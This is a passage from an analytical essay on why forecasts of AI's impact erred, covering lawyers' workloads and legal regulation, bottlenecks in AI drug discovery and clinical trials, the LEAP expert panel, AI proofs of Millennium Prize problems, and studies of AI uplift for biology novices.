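### Where the estimate went wrong

Remus and Levy took as much care over AI as over law, but their account of what AI could do has aged badly. They argued that software can only do tasks with an underlying pattern, and that machine learning works poorly on anything far from its training examples. They thought legal writing was beyond those limits because the same case can support opposing arguments, and a lawyer has to decide which facts matter under which law. They judged that computers could not use precedent, and so estimated that software would save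 5% of the time spent on legal writing, which takes up 11.4% of hours at the largest firms and 17.7% at the others.

Language models can now do much of this. GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. In a randomised trial in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six realistic legal tasks, some with AI and some without. AI raised productivity on five of the six, by between 34% and 140% depending on the task and the tool. A general-purpose model improved the students' analysis but also introduced some invented material. When students used a tool that searched legal sources before answering, their work contained no more invented material than work done without AI. The assignments were short and involved no clients or opponents, so the trial measured what the tools can do but not how they will affect the legal profession.

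Legal writing, drafting, research, and analysis and strategy together fill 45.4% of the hours on the invoices. If language models halved the time lawyers spend on these tasks and everything else in the estimate stayed the same, the total saving would rise from 13.8% to almost 30%. This update is rough because the halving is only an assumption, but it shows that the estimate could double without any change in how lawyers divide their time.

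Ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for the error, because Remus and Levy had asked computer scientists, and their acknowledgements include several prominent AI researchers. Most AI experts in 2016 did not expect language models to write legal arguments within a decade. Remus and Levy also wrote that anyone predicting radical innovation ought to explain their reasoning. This was a fair demand to make of the Susskinds, who dated their prediction only to a future "technology-based Internet society", but forecasters who expected a breakthrough they couldn't describe in advance had no way to meet it.

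### How a capability becomes cheaper legal help, or doesn't

Even if an AI can write a competent legal document, several things still have to happen before a client gets a better result for less money. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), by the Harvard law student Justin Curl and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines most of them.

Someone has to be allowed to offer the service. American states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to another person's circumstances, and in some places doing so is a felony. The essay's main example is debt collection, which produces about 4 million lawsuits a year. More than 70% of the people sued lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but its options include terms such as "laches" (a defence based on the other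 side's delay). A nonprofit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill it in, and went to court to ensure this was legal. It won an injunction, but an appeals court threw it out. An AI could easily explain the form, but nobody knows whether a company offering that AI would be breaking the law. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, has faced lawsuits on this point in at least four states since 2011.

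Other rules allow only lawyers to own law firms, which keeps out investors who might build large, cheap services around AI. Arizona dropped its restrictions, and the number of businesses licensed under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tightened its requirements, and the number there fell from 39 to 11. Both states had access to the same AI, so the share of providers using AI for services like these depends heavily on what a state's supreme court decides.

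Licensing doesn't stop lawyers from using AI themselves, but liability makes them slower to rely on it, because a lawyer who signs a court filing answers for what is in it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts have since punished many others for the same thing. A careful lawyer therefore has to look up every case an AI cites, which reduces the time saved. Some clients are also paying for accountability. Remus and Levy note that a company may want a lawyer's advice partly so that it can later defend itself by saying it followed that advice. Liability might get cheaper as models improve, since insurers could charge less for AI-assisted work if it turned out to contain fewer mistakes. One reader of the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, where the essay also appeared, commented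 that liability doesn't get cheaper and had always been the real constraint, which seems too strong.

Billing by the hour weakens a law firm's incentive to use AI. A firm that charges $500 an hour earns $5,000 for a ten-hour job. If AI cuts the job to five hours, the firm earns $2,500 unless it raises its rate, charges a fixed fee or finds more work. But clients can press for lower bills. They forced firms to move document review to cheaper lawyers, and in 2011 a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to have first- or second-year lawyers on their cases. Hourly billing therefore probably delays the adoption of AI but doesn't prevent it.

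The last obstacle is that the opponent also has AI. A lawsuit depends on which side argues better, so if both can produce twice as many good arguments, neither is closer to winning and the judge has twice as much to read. Each side can also gain by making the other spend money. Curl and colleagues describe lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard for opposing counsel to read. Digital search should have made discovery cheaper, but there were also far more documents to search and demand. Large American companies reported that their average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016.

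This evidence is suggestive at best. The litigation figures come from companies with an interest in limiting discovery, and Curl and colleagues admit that the data are too limited to show what digitisation caused. They also accept that the argument doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as estate planning. It also doesn't apply to a small firm's paperwork. In a 2017 survey, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day, and AI that found clients and collected payments could free many of the remaining hours.

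The arms race affects jobs as well as prices because it raises d, the demand for legal work. If half of firms use the AI and get the saving of almost 30%, demand would have to grow by only about 17% for lawyers to work as many hours as before. Opposing lawyers answering each other's extra filings could produce that growth without making clients any better off. Rising fees alongside record employment are consistent with this, but also with lawyers barely using AI so far.

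### "AI as Normal Technology" and the reply to it

The essay on law applies an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which people can and should stay in control of, and argue that its effects depend on how it spreads through society rather than on what it can do in a laboratory. Roblog's *AI won’t automatically make legal services cheaper* (2026) summarises why they expect this to take decades: organisations have to change how they work. Curl and colleagues say better models haven't yet led to more reliable legal products, since lawyers need time to learn the tools and rebuild their routines around them.

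The best reply is that AI may not need institutions to adapt to it. Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, but an AI that reads and writes ordinary documents can do a junior lawyer's work through the emails and files a firm already uses, and can help install itself. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue similarly in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often start using AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it. A defendant in a debt case can already ask a general-purpose chatbot what "laches" means, whatever rules apply to companies that offer legal help.

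The reply is strong for delays that come from learning and reorganising, because AI could shorten them. It is weaker for delays that come from rules and opponents, because a more capable AI doesn't gain the right to represent someone in court, and the other side can use it too.

Curl and colleagues argue that even if AI did almost all legal work at no cost, judges would still need time to decide cases and clients would need time to understand their contracts. They acknowledge that this rests on a view about what people should want. That is a weak point in the argument, because some state courts already run "judgeless courtrooms" for debt cases, and most people accept privacy policies without reading them. Curl and colleagues think people skip the reading because they can't negotiate the terms. If that explanation is wrong, the need for human time could disappear wherever a fast answer is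 cheap enough.

### Which side of each forecast failed

The 2011 articles were right about the software, which studies found identified relevant documents more accurately than human reviewers, but they misjudged the field. Document review was a small part of most lawyers' work, and law firms had already handed much of it to others. Reading a few invoices would have corrected the error, and Dorf corrected part of it from general knowledge of the profession.

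The Susskinds were right that machines would become able to do much of what lawyers do, but they gave no date, so we can't tell whether they were wrong about how quickly the field would change. Lippe and Katz made their forecast conditional on an AI that arguably now exists. Most lawyers are still employed, so what they have misjudged so far is the legal profession rather than AI. Katz teaches law, so knowing a profession evidently doesn't stop someone from expecting it to collapse.

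Goldman's economists were, if anything, too cautious about AI, since their limit of grade 4 excludes tasks that language models now attempt routinely. They did not forecast AI adoption or demand for legal work. Readers who took the 44% as a share of jobs added their own assumptions that every firm would use AI and that nobody would want more legal work. Neither assumption has held so far.

Remus and Levy made the opposite mistake to Hinton's. They knew how lawyers spend their time but underestimated AI. Yet their broad conclusion, that automation would affect lawyers less than the headlines claimed, has held up better than any of the other forecasts, partly through luck. They assumed that demand for legal work would stay flat. If firms had saved 13.8% of hours, demand would have had to grow by 16% to keep employment level. Legal employment has reached a record, so either lawyers saved less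 time than Remus and Levy expected or clients wanted much more work.

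## Drug discovery and the steps AI does not speed up

The forecasts about radiologists and lawyers were mostly about how much human work would be left, but with medicines, people want to know how soon new ones will arrive. Doctors can't test a molecule in patients until someone has found it, so speeding up one step shortens the whole process by at most the time that step took.

### The bottleneck calculation

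A bottleneck is a step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a share p of the total time becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Counting the old total as 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the faster part takes p/k, so the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

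A hypothetical drug takes 12 years to reach approval. Discovery, which includes finding a molecule and testing it in cells and animals, takes four of those years, and trials in people take eight. If AI makes discovery ten times faster (p = 1/3, k = 10), discovery takes about five months and the whole route takes 8.4 years, which is 1.43 times faster. Even if discovery took no time, the route would take eight years. Halving the length of the trials would also cut the route to eight years, with no AI in discovery.

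These round numbers are realistic. OpenAI puts median clinical development at 8.3 years and the full path at 12 to 15, so if discovery took no time, the full path would be 1.4 to 1.8 times faster. Trials have also been getting longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI could eventually take five years off discovery, but that nobody could skip the human safety trials.

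Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. The survey results are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog does no harm if it lets them pick better hypotheses to test.

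Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If one part of the work runs 2.8 times as fast and the whole runs 1.3 times as fast, the formula gives a p of about 0.36, which would make writing code roughly a third of the work of releasing software. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range. Some of the extra code may also have been worth less, since downloads did not rise to match.

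### Most candidates fail

The formula doesn't account for most drugs failing before approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, cite an industry benchmark of 10% for success in clinical development. So a company that puts 100 drugs into trials can expect about 10 approvals. If AI chose better candidates and raised that to 20, patients would get twice as many new drugs, although each would still take eight years to test.

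Clinical trials have three main phases. Phase I checks a drug's safety in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that it works in patients, and Phase III tests it on large numbers of people to support approval. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) analyzed companies built around AI and found that their molecules succeeded in Phase I 80–90% of the time, well above the industry's historical average. In Phase II they succeeded only about 40% of the time, similar to the rate for other drugs, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

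If 85% of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase I, 40% of those pass Phase II and 57.8% of those pass Phase III, about 20% would get through all three. That would be twice the benchmark, before any rejections by regulators. The Phase III figure is the average for all drugs, from *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) by Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper. Nobody yet knows the Phase III rate for AI-discovered drugs, and their Phase II rate comes from few trials.

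Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist at Novartis who speaks only for himself, offers a reason the advantage might disappear in Phase II. In Cambridge Healthtech Institute's *PEGS-The Chain Episode 77* (2025), he ranked a drug chemist's problems by difficulty. The easiest is which molecule to make next and how to make it, followed by how potent and selective it has to be. A much harder one is whether the molecule acts on the right target, meaning the protein or process in the body that the drug is supposed to change. Lowe says about 85% of drugs fail in trials, and that a lot of those failures come from "picking the wrong damn target". Excellent AI-designed molecules for the wrong target would do well in Phase I but no better than other drugs in Phase II.

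### Where AI-discovered drugs stand

No drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market by summer 2026, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. The 2025 paper on rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring and one of the most advanced candidates, noted that none had yet got through Phase III. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had no drug in trials in January 2026.

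Some candidates have failed. BenevolentAI used its software to identify three enzymes, already targeted by cancer drugs, as having a new role in itch and inflammation. Its eczema candidate then missed its goals in a Phase II trial, MedCity News (2023) reported, and the company dropped the programme and restructured. A candidate from Sumitomo Pharma also failed in trials.

The number of AI-discovered drugs depends on what counts as AI-discovered. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* separates drugs that AI designed from drugs that it helped to improve or to match with a new disease. The last group includes baricitinib, an arthritis drug that AI helped to identify as a treatment for COVID-19. So on a loose definition, AI has already succeeded. In 2026, people also credited AI with a cancer vaccine from Moderna. The publication Transformer calls this a stretch,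 since the vaccine's developers used older machine learning methods and its Phase I trial began before ChatGPT existed.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known optimistic forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The five to ten years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

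Amodei accounts for bottlenecks, using the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a field gains little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He lists five limits: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, legal and social constraints, and the laws of physics. He therefore rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, because over time a very capable AI could find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing experiments that no longer need live animals.

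Amodei expects a large speed-up in biology because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that this would make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, but he is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up because scientists have to run some experiments one after another.

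Under the bottleneck formula, one drug could arrive ten times sooner only if the steps that AI can't speed up took less than a tenth of the present 12 years, or little more than a year. The formula limits how soon one drug arrives, but not how many arrive together. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and doctors could test them all at once, patients would eventually get ten times as many, after the same eight-year wait. This is the strongest point in Amodei's favour, and people who quote the formula against him tend to miss it.

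An eight-year wait would still use up most of his five to ten years, so his forecast also depends on faster trials. He argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to measure drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Very effective drugs move faster, as when regulators cleared the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. He imagines a drug taking about a year from start to finish.

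### The replies from drug researchers

Teslo replied after Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She says he confuses the probability that a trial succeeds with the speed at which it runs. A better molecule doesn't speed up patient recruitment or the progression of a disease.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a bone disease common in women after menopause. Scientists can reproduce the bone loss in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that work in the rats usually work in people. Osteoporosis drugs therefore succeed in Phase III 83.7% of the time, far above the average. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. The trials have to show that the drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent and unpredictable, so they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1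 billion. Companies could already pick good osteoporosis drugs but mostly stopped developing them. Cheap older treatments probably also put them off, which makes the example a little less clear-cut than she presents it.

Amodei has a good answer to part of this, because the size of a trial depends heavily on how well the drug works. Suppose that 3% of untreated patients break a bone during a trial, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual level of statistical significance. They need about 7,600 people if the drug cuts that figure to 2%, but only about 700 if it cuts it to 0.3%. With the more effective drug, they could instead enrol all 7,600 and finish in months, but they would learn nothing about harms that take years to appear. Teslo grants that researchers sometimes stop trials early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but doesn't think this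 can shorten development in general.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI will find drugs with effects that large. Teslo doubts that AI can come close to predicting trial results without far more data from people, because it learns mostly from cells and animals. Those data come from trials, so she wants many more small early ones. Lowe's doubts are about biology itself. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, once argued that drug discovery should learn from the rapid progress of semiconductors. As LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) recounts, Lowe answered that people built chips from rules they understood, whereas biology came from billions of years of evolution.

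Both sides can cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can solve a problem that had defeated decades of careful modelling. Transformer points out that AlphaFold learned from a large, clean database of protein structures built by generations of biologists, and that nothing similar exists for cancer. The sceptics are more convincing about the next few years. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes running experiments and inventing new ways to measure things, so in principle it could build the missing databases, but only as fast as work with cells and patients allows.

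Lowe's 2025 claim that rearranging existing texts can't create any new knowledge is much less convincing than his claims about biology. It is wrong as a general rule, since language models have since proved open problems in mathematics. It is more plausible for biology, where new knowledge usually requires an experiment.

A tenfold rise in good drug candidates would help patients only if someone paid for the trials, which is the best reply to Amodei's point about testing many drugs at once. Ben Liu runs Formation Bio, a company that uses AI to run trials, so he has a stake in this question. In The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, he recalls offering a promising drug to a large pharmaceutical company, which replied, "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute." Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* adds that the number of drugs in development has doubled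 while approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Better candidates would attract some of the money for trials, since investors would lose less on failures.

Regulators could also change the pace. In a June 2026 essay that Axios reported on, Amodei asked for reforms so that agencies such as the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster. Teslo favors Australia's approach, in which an ethics committee can clear most early trials and researchers only have to notify the regulator. Based on informal interviews, she estimates that this is about twice as fast as the US process. Trials are therefore slow partly because of policy, which neither biologists nor AI experts are especially well placed to predict.

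Ignorance of the field is a poor explanation for Amodei's optimism. He worked in biology and neuroscience laboratories, and his essay contains most of the objections that people now raise against it. But the disagreement is largely about clinical trials, which laboratory scientists know secondhand, much as oncologists know radiology. It is too early to judge his forecast, though he conceded in summer 2026 that companies including Anthropic "haven't yet delivered" on their promises to benefit the world.

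### What the LEAP panel expects

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, respondents give low, middle and high estimates and write down their reasons. A few questions cannot be settled by outside facts, so panellists predict what the panel itself will say in 2030. These questions can mislead readers. The Institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after a critic found that the Institute had misreported the answers to one of them.

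The Institute chose these experts for their knowledge of AI and its effects, so few of them are experts on drugs. In August and September 2025 it asked 277 of them, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, to predict what share of sales of recently approved drugs in the United States would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median expert forecasts of 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. The other groups broadly agreed about 2027 and 2030, but for 2040 the public's median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 45%. As a group, the superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the share would exceed 70%.

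Superforecasters and experts gave similar answers on most questions, including one about mathematics, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more from AI. On this question, the superforecasters expected more. The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

Panellists with low forecasts for 2027 pointed out that approval takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered Phase III. For later years, optimists and sceptics often drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Optimists cited the success rates of AI-discovered drugs in Phase I, and others answered that the advantage had vanished in Phase II. Optimists thought AI would be a standard tool by 2040, while sceptics said drug companies are slow to adopt new methods. Some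 optimists expected one or two hugely successful drugs to dominate sales, but sceptics thought AI might mainly produce treatments for rare diseases, which sell less. Forecasts also depended on definitions, as people who counted almost any use of machine learning gave higher numbers.

The Institute sorted these reasons by whether a forecast was high or low, not by group, so they don't show why superforecasters gave higher forecasts than the experts. The length of trials explains why the groups agreed about 2030 but disagreed about 2040. A drug on sale in 2030 would normally have been in trials for years by the time of the survey, so panellists could see roughly what was coming. By 2040, drugs that nobody has discovered yet will have had time to finish trials.

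The superforecasters gave their 45% in response to a question about AI's share of sales. That share could rise without drugs arriving any sooner, so the figure doesn't show that they agree with Amodei about speed. If companies use AI in every project in 2040 and still get about 50 approvals a year, most sales will come from AI-discovered drugs, but patients will wait as long as they do now. To test Amodei's forecast, the panel would have to predict the number of drugs approved each year or the time from first trial to approval.

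## Mathematics and virology, where people in the field underestimated AI

In the same survey that covered AI's share of drug sales, LEAP asked its panel how likely it was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for the solution of each of these seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert answered 10%, 20% and 60%. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, so these forecasters, unlike Hinton, had expected too little of it.

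### Why the forecasts were low

One panellist who knew the field wrote that current AI couldn't do creative mathematical work "at all". It could get new results with known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Others thought the problems needed deep new concepts, which a pattern-matching system could not supply. A mathematician on the panel was unimpressed by AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because gifted school students can solve its problems in an afternoon. Another expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the prize problems.

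Many panellists also relied on the base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened. One problem had been solved in 25 years. If problems keep being solved at that average rate, the chance that at least one is solved within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). The table compares this rule's forecasts with those of the median expert and of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP co-author who explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

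| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Mayland | One problem every 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 46% |

Up to 2030, the median expert's figures almost exactly match the rule's. Assuming that AI would take part in every solution but speed none of them up would lead to the same figures. The experts may not have reasoned this way, and a rate calculated from a single event is very uncertain. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving AI at least an even chance by 2030 and another quarter giving it 10% or less.

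Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, and it might take a year or a year and a half. Panellists with low forecasts mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland gave it more weight than anything else. He couldn't judge the mathematics, so he tried to judge whether Hassabis was a serious person.

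Few of the people who gave these forecasts were mathematicians. The 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. All of these groups, the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Mathematicians defending their own work therefore can't explain the panel's low median.

### What AI did in 2026

Hassabis was off by about two months, although a rival company solved the problem first. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which press reports had identified as the one Hassabis meant. The equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast, and the proof shows that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents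 worked on the proof for 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a certain function. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several checking programs.

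A forecaster who knew the relevant area of mathematics could have made a higher forecast. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed an unusual method for studying fluid equations. By 2023 they had used it on a simpler, frictionless version to show that the fluid can break down if a sufficiently irregular outside force acts on it. The prize problem requires a smooth force, and that was the main gap left to close. Both OpenAI and a rival pair, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, relied heavily on this work. The gap looks small partly because we know that someone closed it.

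Some of LEAP's optimists had also correctly picked out Navier–Stokes, but they thought it would suit numerical exploration by computer. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method doesn't use computers.

### What mathematicians had forecast

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. Litt would win $250 if he was right and lose $750 if he was wrong, so the bet made sense for him only if he gave AI less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

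Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, less than 18 months after making it. OpenAI had just released solutions to ten open questions. He explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that AI had not yet met the terms, but that he expected it to very soon. In 2025 he had thought AI would probably produce high-quality research within a couple of decades.

Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, made a forecast that was further off. Not long before Alpöge's announcement, he guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. He can't have been judging AI by 2025 systems, because by then AI had solved many open problems.

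Outsiders did little better. According to Williams, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds of being solved. The 10% forecast may not have been a bad one, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but it leaves little reason to think that mathematicians were worse than other people at seeing this coming. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder describes most mathematicians as "shocked and disoriented", and LEAP's figures suggest that many AI experts would have been surprised too.

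### Why nobody can score LEAP's forecasts yet

LEAP's question is still open, even though AI has solved two of the problems, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

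The Institute therefore can't recognise the Navier–Stokes solution before September 2028, so the forecasts for 2027 will resolve as "no". Mayland gave only 2% because he had read the rules, and many of the panellists with low forecasts had noticed them too. This field knowledge was useful. Given the rules, the median of 10% for 2027 was too high, even though it was far too low as a forecast of what AI could do.

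Recognition by 2030 isn't certain either. The only Millennium Prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the mathematician published his solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but defended its "unhurried" way of evaluating solutions.

Forecasts are often scored by the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the Institute recognises an AI solution by the end of 2030, the median expert's 20% scores 0.64 and Mayland's 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't, the expert scores 0.04 and Mayland 0.16. How quickly the Institute recognises a solution could therefore decide which of them looks like the better judge of AI.

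The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may take especially long to work through because it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Mathematicians are also checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, five specialists might find it harder to agree that nobody could have proved the hypothesis without AI.

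### Solving a problem and understanding it

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but objected that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

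For generations the proxy worked well because nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI can produce the solution without the rest of this happening. The medallists say that companies announce results too quickly to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They add that ideas from AI won't become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

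The Riemann hypothesis is a good example, although its proof came two months later. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true and had written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow from it, so learning that it is true changed little. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution will need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may contain one, but it is so long and rough that nobody can tell yet.

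LEAP's optimists had argued correctly that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. Such checking is also why AI can finish a proof that no person understands. A forecaster who expected AI to solve a Millennium problem, and thereby greatly advance mathematics, would have been right about the solution but perhaps have overestimated how much it advanced the field.

Mathematicians judged this point better than people who know mainly AI, but they showed little foresight, since the declaration came after AI had succeeded. The Clay Institute's rules are stronger evidence. They date from long before anyone expected AI to write proofs, and they already required a solution to be broadly accepted as well as correct.

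Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he replies that their objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of twentieth-century algebra, runs to thousands of pages written over several decades, and no individual can fully absorb it. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof, as it sometimes does for human proofs.

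Nguyen works for a company that builds these systems, and the medallists have spent their lives on the older way of working, so both sides have an interest. But his example supports the medallists' case more than he acknowledges. Somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, whereas mathematicians trying to understand the Riemann proof have to start from nothing.

If understanding is now the bottleneck, there could be more work for mathematicians. Litt points out that academic mathematicians are the only people able to read what OpenAI released, and thinks this could be the start of "an amazing growth period" if universities and funders adapt. In the formula for human hours, c would rise for proving theorems, but the demand for people to explain them would rise too. Someone has to pay for the explaining, and universities have mostly rewarded people for proving things.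 Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends changing hiring and funding accordingly, along with new ways to publish, including databases and expository work.

### Virology and the risk of epidemics

Biology experts made a similar mistake about when AI would reach a given level. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalists how likely it was that an epidemic caused by people, deliberately or accidentally, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI reached several stated capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

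In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had already crossed a threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach until 2030. The experts knew the subject of the test very well, so their error was about AI. It also mattered for their other answers, because an expert who thinks a dangerous capability is five years away will not worry much about 2028. By their own reasoning they should have worried more, but it is unclear how much more, because the 1.5% estimate assumed several capabilities and passing one test meets only part of that assumption.

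But an AI model that passes a test won't necessarily help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half had access to the leading AI models of summer 2025, and the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core set of laboratory tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

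Novices with AI do much better when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to expert performance or above it. The two studies differ much as reading a scan differs from doing a radiologist's job. Biologists have long known that much laboratory skill is manual and can't be learned from a text, so we might expect them to judge this difference well.

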